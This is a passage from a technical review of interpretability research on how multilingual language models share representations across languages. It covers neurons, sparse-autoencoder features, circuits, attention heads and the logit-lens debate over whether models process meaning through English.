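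Riemenschneider and Frank tested what these neurons do by setting the ones that respond to "earthquake" in Spanish text to their typical values and letting the model write without a prompt. At training step 10,000, it wrote about earthquakes in Spanish. At step 400,000, it wrote "Strong earthquakes occurred in Japan on Saturday". By then, the same neurons evidently represented earthquakes without also making the model write in Spanish. This doesn't explain why the text came out in English.

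These results may be consistent with EuroLLM's early alignment. BLOOM was trained on about 341 billion tokens, so step 10,000 is roughly 5 billion tokens and step 100,000 is roughly 50 billion. Most of the change in how BLOOM spreads concepts across its layers had happened by step 100,000, when it had trained on about as many tokens as EuroLLM had at its first checkpoint. This comparison is rough because the models differ in size and data, but both could have gone through an early phase of separation like the one in the models trained on data about invented people.

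Zeng and colleagues found the same trend in the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM. They subtracted the similarity between unrelated sentences in different languages from the similarity between translations. This difference grew during training, while the number of language-specific neurons fell. Subtracting a baseline doesn't fully correct for crowding. In the earlier example, the difference is 0.05 when the common vector has length 3, but shortening that vector to length 1 would raise the difference to 0.25 without changing how well the individual parts match.

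Alignment doesn't always rise steadily during training. Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024), in *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, studied three smaller versions of BLOOM. For grammatical properties such as number and gender, they found the 50 dimensions of the hidden state that carried the most information in each language, and measured how many each pair of languages shared. The overlap fell almost to zero at step 600,000 in the 560-million-parameter model. In the 1.1-billion-parameter model, it fell almost to zero at step 400,000 but later recovered.

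At both points the models also got worse in English, and transfer to other languages fell to about chance level. This looks more like a general breakdown than a specific loss of alignment between languages. Wang and colleagues suggest that smaller models may pass through bad configurations during training, but they acknowledge that the saved files may be faulty.

Some of the checkpoint files may be mislabelled or corrupted. Wang and colleagues found that several checkpoints labelled as different stages of training were identical, and Riemenschneider and Frank left out four that seemed corrupted. One of the identical pairs includes step 10,000 of the 560-million-parameter model, which Riemenschneider and Frank used for their Spanish earthquake example. That checkpoint is probably still an early one, because it behaves very differently from later checkpoints.

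The drops also complicate Wang and colleagues' main finding, that overlap between languages is associated with better transfer. Across checkpoints, average overlap and average accuracy on the three-way task correlated at about 0.8 in the two models with a drop. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which had no drop, the correlation was 0.40 and not statistically significant, though that model had only four usable checkpoints. A broken checkpoint lowers both measures, which could account for much of the correlation in the smaller models. But comparing individual language pairs gave a significant correlation of 0.57 even in the model without a drop, so broken checkpoints probably don't explain the whole link.

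## Which features and circuits do languages share?

Neurons are awkward units for comparing languages, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) mentions one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they must spread each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the hidden state, and for circuits, the paths through which features or other parts of the model affect each other and the output.

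### Splitting a hidden state into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each hidden state as a sum of a few of them:

x = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + ε

Here x is the hidden state, b is a constant vector, v₁ is the direction of the first feature, f₁ is how active that feature is, and ε is whatever the dictionary fails to capture. In the simplest version, training minimises

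‖ε‖ + λ Σ f_i

The first term rewards accuracy. The second penalises activity, so most features are inactive on any given token. Training doesn't specify what each feature should mean, so researchers work it out afterwards by looking at the texts that activate the feature most.

Suppose a model represents "dogs" as 2 × dog + 1 × plural + 1.5 × English, and "chiens" as 2 × dog + 1 × plural + 1.5 × French, where the four features are perpendicular and have length 1. The cosine between the two hidden states is 0.69, which doesn't show which features they share. A good sparse autoencoder would show that they share the dog and plural features and differ only in their language features.

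Real dictionaries are less tidy and depend on the text used to train them. Brinkmann and colleagues trained theirs on 250 million tokens of mostly English text. To test the one for Llama 3, they replaced the model's hidden states with the dictionary's reconstructions and measured how much of its predictive ability remained, where 0% is as bad as setting the hidden states to zero. The model kept 93% in English and French, 86% in Finnish and 81% in Chinese. Such a dictionary could easily miss a feature that the model uses only in Chinese, which would make the languages look more alike than they are.

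### Shared features for grammar

Brinkmann and colleagues studied two models with eight billion parameters. Llama 3 trained on over 90% English text, while the developers of Aya 23 designed it for 23 languages. For each of those languages, the researchers trained classifiers on the middle layer's hidden states to detect grammatical properties, such as past tense or plural number. They then estimated how much each feature affected each classifier:

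effect of feature i ≈ (change in the classifier's score per unit of f_i) × (change in f_i)

They kept the 32 most influential features for each language and property and compared the lists across languages. The overlap, measured as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, reached 50%, or about 21 shared features. In Llama 3, one feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages in the study that mark grammatical gender. The overlap was mostly similar in the two models, so training mainly on English did not prevent Llama 3 from sharing grammatical features between other languages.

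Next they tested whether the classifiers depended on the features that mattered in at least two languages. When they removed all of these features, the average accuracy of Llama 3's classifiers fell to 61%, which they describe as close to chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of them lowered it to 64%.

This is good evidence that the classifiers rely on shared features, but the second result is less striking because the researchers ranked features partly by how strongly they affected the classifiers. The top quarter therefore contained the strongest features as well as the most multilingual ones. A classifier can also rely on a feature that the model doesn't use. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features strongly affected a classifier but had little effect on the text the model wrote.

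The researchers therefore tested the features during translation between English, French, German and Turkish. They set a single feature to a high or low value while Llama 3 translated a sentence, then checked whether the grammar had changed, for example from present to past tense. Changing one feature was often enough, though not for some properties, and it rarely affected other grammatical properties. The researchers had to tune the feature's strength for each language and property, and pushing it far beyond its normal range sometimes produced nonsense.

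### From features to circuits

A sparse autoencoder describes the hidden state at one layer, so it can't show how one feature leads to another. Dividing each layer into two parts helps trace those steps. Attention heads bring information from earlier positions to the current one. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately, using the neurons discussed earlier.

A transcoder learns to reproduce what an MLP does, using sparse features in place of neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a method based on cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to several MLPs at once. The features at layer ℓ have activities

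a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

where x_ℓ is the residual stream, E_ℓ is a learned matrix that detects features, and JumpReLU sets any activity below a threshold to zero. The transcoder then estimates the MLP's output from the features at that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a₁ + D_{2→ℓ} a₂ + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

Each D is another learned matrix. A feature can feed directly into later layers, so the transcoder doesn't need a new copy of it at every layer, which makes the circuit easier to follow.

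An attribution graph shows how these features affected each other on one prompt. The influence of feature s on a later feature t is

A_{s→t} = a_s × w_{s→t}

where a_s is the activity of s and w_{s→t} is the strength of the connection. For example, if a feature for "opposite" has an activity of 4 and a connection strength of 0.5, it contributes 2 to a later feature. If the other contributions are 1.2 and −0.5, the later feature receives 2.7 in total and becomes active if that exceeds its threshold. The full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers keep only the most influential. Their usual settings remove about nine tenths of the nodes while losing about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains.

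The method has several weak points:

- **Imperfect reconstruction.** When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their best transcoder, its top prediction matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. To match the model exactly on one prompt, they add the missing part back in as "error nodes", whose origin the graph can't explain.
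- **Unexplained attention.** The graph takes as given which earlier positions each head attends to. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later gets as far as "Aunt", the graph shows that the model's "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show why the model looked there.
- **Features that are too narrow.** The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes with "during", and found no feature active on all twelve. Features became narrower as the dictionary grew. A large enough dictionary might similarly split one shared feature into an English one and a French one.
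- **Different mechanisms.** A transcoder can produce the right output in a different way from the original model. Researchers therefore have to change features in the original model and check that the effects match the graph.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

In a companion study from March 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and compared the attribution graphs. The three circuits had the same main parts:

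1. Features for small size become active at "small", "petit" or "小".
2. At the end of the prompt, features for antonyms become active.
3. Together, these lead to features for largeness that work in all three languages.
4. Separate features track the language of the prompt, for example by responding to an opening quotation mark in French text. They combine with the features for largeness to produce "large", "grand" or "大".

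The researchers grouped 27 features into the multilingual parts of the circuit. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three graphs after weaker connections were removed. Many of the same features were therefore active in each language, but their influence differed between languages.

Next, the researchers changed one part of the circuit at a time in the model itself.

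| Part | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Antonym features replaced with synonym features | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Operand | Features for small size replaced with features for heat | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language | Features for one language replaced with those for another | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

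The synonym and heat features came from English prompts, but they also worked in French and Chinese. This is much stronger evidence of shared features than the graphs alone, since a French circuit with a separate representation of heat should not respond to the English feature. The intervention resembles the concept patching described earlier, but acts on individual features instead of whole hidden states.

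The changes were large, though. The synonym features were set to six times their normal activity, although about four times was enough to switch the answer in all three languages. The graph also shows that the model uses shared features to turn "small" into "large", but it doesn't fully explain how. The antonym features influence the answer partly by changing where attention heads attend, and the method can't trace that.

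To see how common shared features are, the researchers translated paragraphs on many subjects into French and Chinese and recorded which features became active anywhere in each version. They used unrelated paragraphs in the same languages as a baseline. Relative to this baseline, the overlap between translations was low near the input and output and higher in the middle layers. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet. This fits other evidence that limited capacity isn't the main reason models share representations, but the researchers compared only two models, so something other than size may explain the difference.

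The overlap also depends on how much text the model has read. In preliminary results, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) compared the first and last sentences of English paragraphs with those of their French translations. The last sentences usually shared more features than the first, but for unrelated paragraphs they shared fewer. Features that are active in any long text would have increased the overlap between unrelated paragraphs too, so the more likely explanation is that the model represents the meaning more fully once it has more context.

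### Changing the mix of languages

Claude 3.5 Haiku's training data is not public, so studying it can't show how the balance of languages affects the circuits. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Four 12-layer models used training text that was 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% English, with the rest split evenly, so each of the other languages made up only 2.5% of the most uneven mix. The researchers trained both the tokenizer and the transcoders on equal amounts of all five languages, which avoids the English bias in Brinkmann and colleagues' dictionary.

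They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread across the languages, using the entropy measure that Tang and colleagues applied to neurons, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature scores 1 if it is active equally often in all five languages, 0.43 if it is active equally often in two and inactive in the rest, and 0 if it is active in only one.

In all four models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. The paper describes this as U-shaped, although the curve is an upside-down U. The pattern also appeared in a 12-layer model trained on equal amounts of German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with no English corpus. Its score peaked at layers 5 and 6. A shared middle stage therefore doesn't require a dominant language or, apart from any stray English in the web text, English at all. (Whether models trained mostly on English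 favour it is a separate question.)

Models with only four layers had similar scores at every layer. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the pattern appears only above a certain model size. But the four-layer models were also trained on different data, simple children's stories translated into the five languages, so this comparison can't separate the effect of depth from the effect of the training data.

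The researchers' evidence does not establish their conclusion that the shared middle stage is a property of the architecture. They trained all their models on real languages, which have similar structures and are linked by names, numerals and mixed text. The models trained on two copies of English also used every layer for both, yet they failed to align the copies.

Like a neuron count, the entropy score can't show whether a feature responds to the same thing in each language. Harrasse and colleagues partly addressed this with attribution graphs. For prompts such as "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", they found groups of middle-layer features with related meanings that were active across languages. Predicting a preposition, such as "of" after "It was a piece", relied mostly on language-specific features. This seems reasonable, because "of" has no single counterpart in other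 languages as "seasons" does.

Sharing was weaker for languages with less text. The model trained on 90% English gave the wrong answer when asked for the opposite of "men" in Arabic, and its graph lacked a group of features for men and women that was present in most of the other languages. Adding those features back produced the right answer, but the researchers tried multipliers of up to 30 to find one that worked, and they also suppressed features that made the model copy "men". The experiment shows that the model could use the missing features, but their absence may not have been the only problem.

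### How does a model select the output language?

If the middle layers represent "large" in much the same way for every language, something else has to determine whether the model writes "large" or the French "grand". In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features in the first few layers track the language of the prompt, and replacing them changes the language of the answer. Harrasse and colleagues found other language features in the last layers, which are active on 50% to 100% of tokens in their language. The tokens where they are inactive are mostly at the start of a text, where the language may still be unclear.

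The early and late features appear to be parts of one process. In the attribution graphs, the late features receive their input from the early ones and from the tokens, so information about the language can pass alongside the shared representation of meaning. This fits the neuron studies, which found language-specific neurons mainly in the first and last layers.

Harrasse and colleagues tested the late features by switching off those for one language and adding those for another. The corresponding word in the new language rose sharply in the model's ranking, but it usually reached first place only after further adjustments. The late features therefore strongly influence the output language but don't fully determine it. English had fewer of them than the other languages, perhaps because the model produces English by default.

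The paper reports that about 77% to 84% of the features specific to other languages overlap with those specific to English. These figures are hard to interpret because a feature counts as specific to a language only if at least half the texts that activate it are in that language. A feature could be specific to two languages only if exactly half of those texts were in each, so the overlap should be close to zero.

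*How Do Language Models Speak Languages?*, a 2026 study of models that switch language by mistake in the middle of an answer, also found two interacting processes. One tracks the intended language through small groups of neurons, and the other represents the meaning. A model could therefore switch to the wrong language and still give the right answer.

### Attention heads that copy whole words

Attribution graphs don't explain attention, but researchers can study attention heads directly. Some, called induction heads, copy tokens from earlier in the text. Copying one token at a time doesn't work well for translation, because a word and its translation may have different numbers of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that other heads, which they call concept induction heads, seem to copy a word's meaning as a whole.

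To find these heads, they used words that the model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing":

1. The model reads a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again, followed by "w".
2. It reads a second prompt in which the first half, including "waxwing", consists of different random tokens.
3. The researchers copy one head's output from the first run into the second, at the position just before the final "w".
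4. They check whether the model now assigns a higher probability to "ax".

A head that raises the probability of "ax" probably carries information about the whole word, because a head that copied only the next token would help with "w" but not with "ax". These heads also tend to attend to the last token of a word, where Dumas and colleagues patched in concepts from another language.

Feucht and colleagues then disabled each kind of head in Llama 2. The model read a list of ten words and had to continue a second list of their translations, synonyms or antonyms. Without the concept heads, it did worse at all three tasks but could still copy nonsense. Without the token-copying heads, it could still translate but could no longer copy nonsense, and it sometimes paraphrased sentences it was asked to copy exactly.

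Feucht and colleagues found the concept heads using names and phrases from an English dataset, yet disabling them damaged translation into English from all five languages tested. That suggests the model uses the same heads to copy an English word and to translate a foreign one. The researchers go further and conclude that the representations these heads output are independent of language. The separation between concept heads and token-copying heads was weaker for single-token words, and disabling the token-copying heads had less clear effects in Pythia, one of the four models.

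### Do shared circuits follow shared grammar?

Grammar is a harder test of sharing than translation because languages differ in the grammar they require. English verbs agree with their subjects ("the dog barks", "the dogs bark"), but Swedish verbs don't. If sharing depends on the task, languages with subject-verb agreement should share a circuit for it, and languages without it should have less need for that circuit.

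Earlier studies compared two languages at a time. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) traced how Gemma 2B, a Google model, makes verbs agree with their subjects in English and Spanish. In both languages, the same attention head in layer 13 adds a signal to the residual stream. The signal points one way for singular subjects and the opposite way for plural ones. A neuron in that layer's MLP responds to the signal. The neuron promotes plural verbs when its activation is positive and singular verbs when it is negative.

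They estimated the direction of this signal from English sentences only, then added it to the head's output while the model read Spanish sentences. This switched the predicted Spanish verbs from singular to plural, and subtracting it did the reverse. The model's other top predictions barely changed. This is unusually direct evidence of a shared direction with a specific function, although English and Spanish are fairly similar languages. In 2025 Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared English with Chinese on two tasks and also found evidence that models use the same circuit when both languages use the same grammatical process.

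Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, extended the comparison to 29 languages and six models, including BLOOM, Llama and Qwen. They used prompts of the form "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", adapted to each language. They then ran the same prompt with a different pronoun, such as "I", and replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output from the "he" run. If Δ is how far the score for "speaks" exceeds the score for "speak", the effect of the head is

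M = (Δ_patched − Δ_I) / (Δ_he − Δ_I)

For example, if Δ is 3 after "he" and −2 after "I", and replacing one head raises it from −2 to −1, that head accounts for a fifth of the difference. Repeating this for every head gives a map of which heads matter for agreement. The researchers then measured how well the maps for different languages correlated.

Among the 24 languages whose verbs agree with their subjects in these tests, the average correlation was 0.59. These languages include Finnish, Hindi, Hungarian, Spanish and Turkish, so the sharing isn't limited to close relatives. The correlation varied a lot from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of 0.32, and its average ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on which pronouns were involved.

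This measure requires two different verb forms, so it doesn't work for Chinese, Danish, Norwegian or Swedish, which lack verb agreement. To include them, Gidi and colleagues used a looser measure of how much each head raised the score of the correct verb. By this measure, languages with agreement resembled each other much more than they resembled those four, which didn't resemble each other much either.

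English is the best test because its verbs change only after "he", "she" or "it". In all six models, the English map was more similar to the maps of languages with agreement when the English verb had to change than when it didn't. Comparing English with itself rules out many other explanations, such as its alphabet or its share of the training data. The models seem to use the same circuit for two languages when both require the same operation, whatever else the languages have in common.

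Gidi and colleagues also report that heads important in two languages attend to similar things in both, with an average similarity of about 0.93. This is less impressive than it sounds because they summarised attention with only three numbers: the shares going to the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else. They describe the average profiles of languages with and without agreement as clearly different, yet even these have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

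The study is also limited to attention heads. It leaves out the MLPs, where Ferrando and Costa-jussà found the neuron that uses the signal. Its prompts are grammar exercises rather than ordinary sentences, and it includes only cases where the model chose the right verb. In languages with agreement, it also includes only verbs whose two forms differ in just the last token. A model might share less between languages when it handles irregular verbs or agreement across a long sentence.

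### How does training build a shared circuit?

Most of these studies examined finished models, but Gidi and colleagues looked at eight checkpoints of a smaller version of BLOOM. They found that the maps for different languages generally became more similar as training went on. Some pairs of languages converged early then levelled off, while others converged more gradually. As noted earlier, a few of BLOOM's checkpoint files may be faulty, but a trend across several checkpoints is less likely to be an artefact.

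*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) followed individual features through training with a sparse autoencoder variant that learns one dictionary for several checkpoints. In multilingual models, features specific to one language gave way to features shared across languages. The study left tracking circuits through training to future work.

Some of the concept induction heads in OLMo-2 copied single tokens earlier in training, so the model may have developed its translation circuits by adapting an existing copying mechanism. Feucht and colleagues saw no such clear pattern in Pythia. Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages and saved it at short intervals to follow how word translation developed. The title of their paper, *Copy First, Translate Later*, gives the same order as in OLMo-2.

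None of this explains why the circuits become shared. Similarity could rise because a model builds separate circuits for English and Finnish and later merges them. The model could also build a circuit for English and then connect Finnish to it, or develop one circuit from the start while the remaining differences gradually fade. To tell these apart, researchers would need to trace the same circuit through closely spaced checkpoints and vary the links between the languages in the training data. Harrasse and colleagues varied the proportions of the languages but traced circuits only in finished models, and the studies that tracked models during training did not vary the data.

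## Is the shared representation really English?

Most of the language models in these studies were trained mainly on English, so the shared representation could be English. A feature for largeness, for example, might represent the English word "large", which the model would use as an intermediate step when processing French or Chinese. Harrasse and colleagues found a shared middle stage even in a model trained without an English corpus, but a model trained mostly on English might still use English for that stage.

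### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

The debate began with Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, who used a method called the logit lens. It takes the final step that normally turns the last hidden state into token probabilities and applies it to a hidden state h from a middle layer:

p(w) ∝ exp( u_w · norm(h) )

As before, u_w is the output vector of token w, and norm is a rescaling that the model applies first. The result shows which token the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

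In their main example, Wendler and colleagues gave Llama 2 four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur", the French for "flower". The right answer is "花", but in the middle layers the lens favoured "flower", even though neither the question nor the answer is in English. They repeated this with 353 prompts in German, French and Russian, using only Chinese answers that are single tokens and have single-token English translations. In the 80-layer version of Llama 2, the lens gave nearly random tokens up to layer 40, then favoured the English word from layer 41 to 70, and the Chinese word only in the last ten layers. About 90% of Llama 2's training text was English and 0.13% was Chinese.

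### Three explanations for "flower"

The simplest explanation is that the model uses English as a pivot language, translating "fleur" into "flower" and then "flower" into "花". Wendler and colleagues quote a 2023 news report according to which such a model "thinks in English" and translates into Estonian at the last moment.

They preferred a different explanation, in which the middle layers represent concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. Their main evidence was that only a small part of each middle-layer state pointed in the directions of the output vectors. The rest can't affect which token the lens picks, so the state must hold much more than an English word.

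It is also possible that the English comes from the lens. The lens can only output tokens, so even a language-neutral concept appears as a token from some language. Suppose the output vector for "flower" is 1 × flower concept + 1 × English, and the one for "花" is 0.5 × flower concept + 1 × Chinese, because the model was trained on much less Chinese and links the Chinese word to the concept less strongly. The flower concept, English and Chinese directions are perpendicular and have length 1.

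| Hidden state | Score for "flower" | Score for "花" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × flower concept | 4 | 2 |
| 4 × flower concept + 1 × English | 5 | 2 |
| 4 × flower concept + 3 × Chinese | 4 | 5 |

The first state contains no English, but the lens makes "flower" about seven times as likely as "花". The second state leans toward English, and "flower" is again more likely. In the third, a later layer has added the output language, and "花" is more likely.

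Wendler and colleagues' sketch resembles the first row, since they think English words are more strongly tied to the concepts. The last two explanations therefore overlap, but they differ on whether the closeness to English affects what the model does or only what researchers see.

### Does the model make its decisions in English?

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that the representation's bias toward English affects what the model does. They had four models write whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether each word's English equivalent appeared in an earlier layer. When Llama 3.1 wrote a French sentence about a boat, "eau", "lac" and "soleil" first appeared as "water", "lake" and "sun", but "du" and "le" did not appear in English first.

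Nouns and verbs went through English far more often than grammatical words, at least in Llama 3.1 and Aya 23. This is evidence against a full translation into English, which would need words such as "the" and "of". The overall rate of going through English also varied between models. For Mandarin, which shares no spellings with English, the rate was 71% in Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya 23, which trained on the most languages. These figures depend on the same lens as before, so a lens effect is still possible.

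Schut and colleagues' steering experiment doesn't have this problem. To push a model toward a topic, they took its hidden state for a word on that topic, subtracted its state for a contrasting word, and added the difference to the model's hidden states as it wrote. English words generally made better steering vectors than words in the language the model was writing. They conclude that the model chooses its topic words in a space centred on English.

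The subtraction makes this result harder to interpret. If a hidden state is the sum of a concept part and a language part, then

(z_love + z_English) − (z_hate + z_English) = z_love − z_hate

and the language part cancels. French words would give exactly the same vector, so the advantage of English shows that real states are not this tidy. The model's concepts may be closer to English, or it may simply know English words better and represent them with less noise.

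English doesn't always have an advantage either. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 3 toward positive or negative sentiment while it wrote Spanish and Chinese. Steering with the difference between the model's representations of the English words "Good" and "Bad" worked about as well as using the equivalent Spanish or Chinese words. The results might differ from those of Schut and colleagues because sentiment is a broader target than the particular words they steered toward.

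Wu and colleagues also found English words in the middle layers when the input was computer code. After "[1.0, 2.0," in a Python list, Llama 2's middle layers rank "and" above the next number. The researchers then steered the model's use of the Python function "range", which accepts either an end point alone or a start and an end, by using the difference between the output vectors for "start" and "end". With strong enough steering, the model switched from one argument to two in up to 67% of cases. English directions can therefore influence output that isn't in any human language. But an English word's vector presumably contains the concept as well as the language, so the concept alone might explain the effect.

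### Models that trained mostly on something else

Wu and colleagues found that whether English appears in the middle layers depends on which language dominated the training text, which suggests that English isn't special. When Baichuan-2, a mainly Chinese model, processed English text, its middle layers were closer to Chinese tokens than to English ones. In BLOOM, whose training languages were more balanced, no language was clearly closest. The closest tokens were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning, yet translations still had more similar hidden states than unrelated sentences did. Evidently, a model can share representations between languages even when the lens doesn't match those representations to any one language.

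*Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng et al., 2024) compared Llama 2 with two Japanese models of the same size. Swallow is Llama 2 trained further on text that was 90% Japanese, and LLM-jp was trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese. When the answer was a Japanese word, the middle layers favoured English in Llama 2, showed a mixture of English and Japanese in Swallow, and favoured Japanese in LLM-jp.

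LLM-jp's middle layers also depended on the output language, favouring Japanese when the answer was Chinese and English when it was French. The pivot explanation would therefore need a different pivot for each task. A simpler explanation seems to be that the concept is shared and the closest well-learned word depends on the output language.

Japanese and Chinese are hard to tell apart because they share many characters. Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing word pairs that are written differently in the two languages. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) could only sort the tokens in its Japanese reasoning models into English and non-English. By that measure, Qwen-3 shifted to English at an earlier layer than two models developed for Japanese.

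Zhong and colleagues also asked questions whose answers depend on culture, such as which month the Japanese school year starts (April). The answers that first appeared in the middle layers fit the culture of whichever language the lens detected there, and later layers corrected them. If this holds up, the closeness to English isn't just an effect of the lens, because it changes which fact comes up first. But the set of questions was small, and the early answer might just be the most common one in the training text, whatever language the model uses internally.

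### Different lenses find different languages

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three methods to the same hidden states:

- the ordinary logit lens
- the tuned lens, which learns a map for each layer that makes its states resemble the final one before decoding them
- a method that models each language's hidden states as a cloud of points and finds the cloud that best fits a new state

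The ordinary lens showed the most English, while the other two mostly pointed to the languages of the task. In Llama 3.1, for example, the lens still showed a large share of English in layers where the clouds already pointed to the language of the prompt. In the two models with public checkpoints, the tokens and the clouds rarely pointed to the same main language at any point in training.

This doesn't show that the English was an artefact, because the other methods have biases of their own. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it learns to predict the final output, so it would hide any detour through English. The clouds come from texts in each language, so they may pick up traces of the input language that the model no longer uses. Bayazit and colleagues say they can't tell which method is right, and they didn't test any of them by changing the model's states.

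The choice of comparison can have a similar effect. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that the hidden states of well-resourced languages are closer to those of English, and suggests that reasoning converges on English. But it compared each language only with English. French and German might be just as close to each other, in which case English would be one of several languages near a common point rather than the centre.

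In July 2026, Anthropic published a new lens and applied it to a similar example. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change to a middle-layer state would change the final states at the same position and all later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The average is a matrix J for each layer, and the lens is

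p(w) ∝ exp( u_w · norm(J h) )

The Jacobian lens picks out words that a state tends to make the model output at some point, not just as the next word. The logit lens is the special case in which the Jacobian, J, is the identity matrix.

Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of "小" (small). The lens showed "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers alongside the Chinese answer, "大". The researchers then swapped the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" and left the rest of the state unchanged. The answer became "长", the Chinese for "long".

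This shows that the English-looking part of the state has an effect. The paper goes further and suggests that the model in some sense "thinks in English". However, the direction labelled "big" could represent largeness in any language, in which case the swap would work just as well.

Their other results also weaken Wendler and colleagues' argument that a state lying mostly outside the token directions can't be mainly English. They show that a small part of a state can affect the answer more than the rest does. In questions with an unstated intermediate step, the part of a concept's representation that the lens could express in tokens accounted for only 10–15% of its variance. Swapping that part redirected the answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% for swapping everything else.

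### London or 伦敦?

The matrix J is fitted on a collection of text, and in *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the language of that text matters. They fitted one Jacobian lens on 100 English texts and another on 100 Chinese texts, then applied both to the same hidden states. When Qwen3.5 was given a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave "伦敦" for the same hidden state.

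Across four layers of Ministral 3, the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens on 64% to 100% of 80 prompts, compared with 1% to 10% for lenses fitted on different texts in the same language. In Qwen3.5, the English lens produced mostly Latin script and the Chinese lens mostly Chinese characters on 39 of the 80 prompts. This happened less often when each lens was fitted on 300 texts.

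He and colleagues then split the output vectors into features that several tokens can share. When the lenses' top tokens differed, the same feature contributed most to both tokens in 44% of cases in Qwen3.5 and about 60% in Ministral 3. One such pair was "London" and "伦敦". This suggests that the differing tokens were often different names for the same concept.

This is strong evidence that the language of a Jacobian lens's tokens can't show which language the model uses internally. It applies less directly to the 2024 result, because the ordinary logit lens doesn't need to be fitted to text. But that lens still depends on the model's output vectors, which most models learn mainly from English.

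### Separating the language from the meaning

The English in the middle layers could also be a signal about the output language, unrelated to the concept. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, looked for such a signal in the hidden state at the last position of translation prompts. They copied this state from a translation that the model did well into one that it did badly, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the state from a different sentence.

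In Gemma 3, which has 34 layers, they found three steps:

1. At layers 15 and 16, a state from a prompt that asked for English switched the output to English. A state from an unrelated sentence worked equally well, so the effect didn't depend on the meaning.
2. At layer 17, the matching sentence began to work better than the unrelated one. In a separate reading test with four options, patching in the matching state raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while the unrelated state stayed near chance.
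3. Most other output languages could be switched only from about layers 22 to 24, and often only in a minority of cases.

Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.1 followed the same order, though the steps were less distinct in Llama 3.1.

Qian and Scherrer call the first signal an English default. If they are right, the lens might show "flower" because the state combines a neutral concept with a general tendency to write English, as in the second row of the table. But the states that switched the output to English came from prompts for English output. The experiment shows that this request takes effect early, but is weaker evidence that the model tends toward English when the requested language is Chinese.

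Translation quality doesn't settle the question either. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, modelled the quality of translation from language S into language T as

quality(S, T) ≈ μ + α_S + β_T

where μ is the average, α_S depends only on the source language and β_T only on the target. This explained 93% of the variation in Llama 3.1 and 88% in Aya 23, which makes a separate route for each pair of languages unlikely. But a model that translated everything through English would fit the formula too, with α_S measuring how well it gets from S to English and β_T how well it gets from English to T. Dumas and colleagues' averaged states have the same limitation, since an English word would survive averaging as well as a neutral concept would.

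### A test with two words for "know"

Full translation into English now looks unlikely, and the Chinese and Japanese models rule out English as a universal pivot. A model trained mostly on English might still pass individual nouns and verbs through English words. To test this, researchers need distinctions that English doesn't make. For example, English uses "know" for both facts and people, while German uses "wissen" for facts and "kennen" for people, and French uses "savoir" and "connaître".

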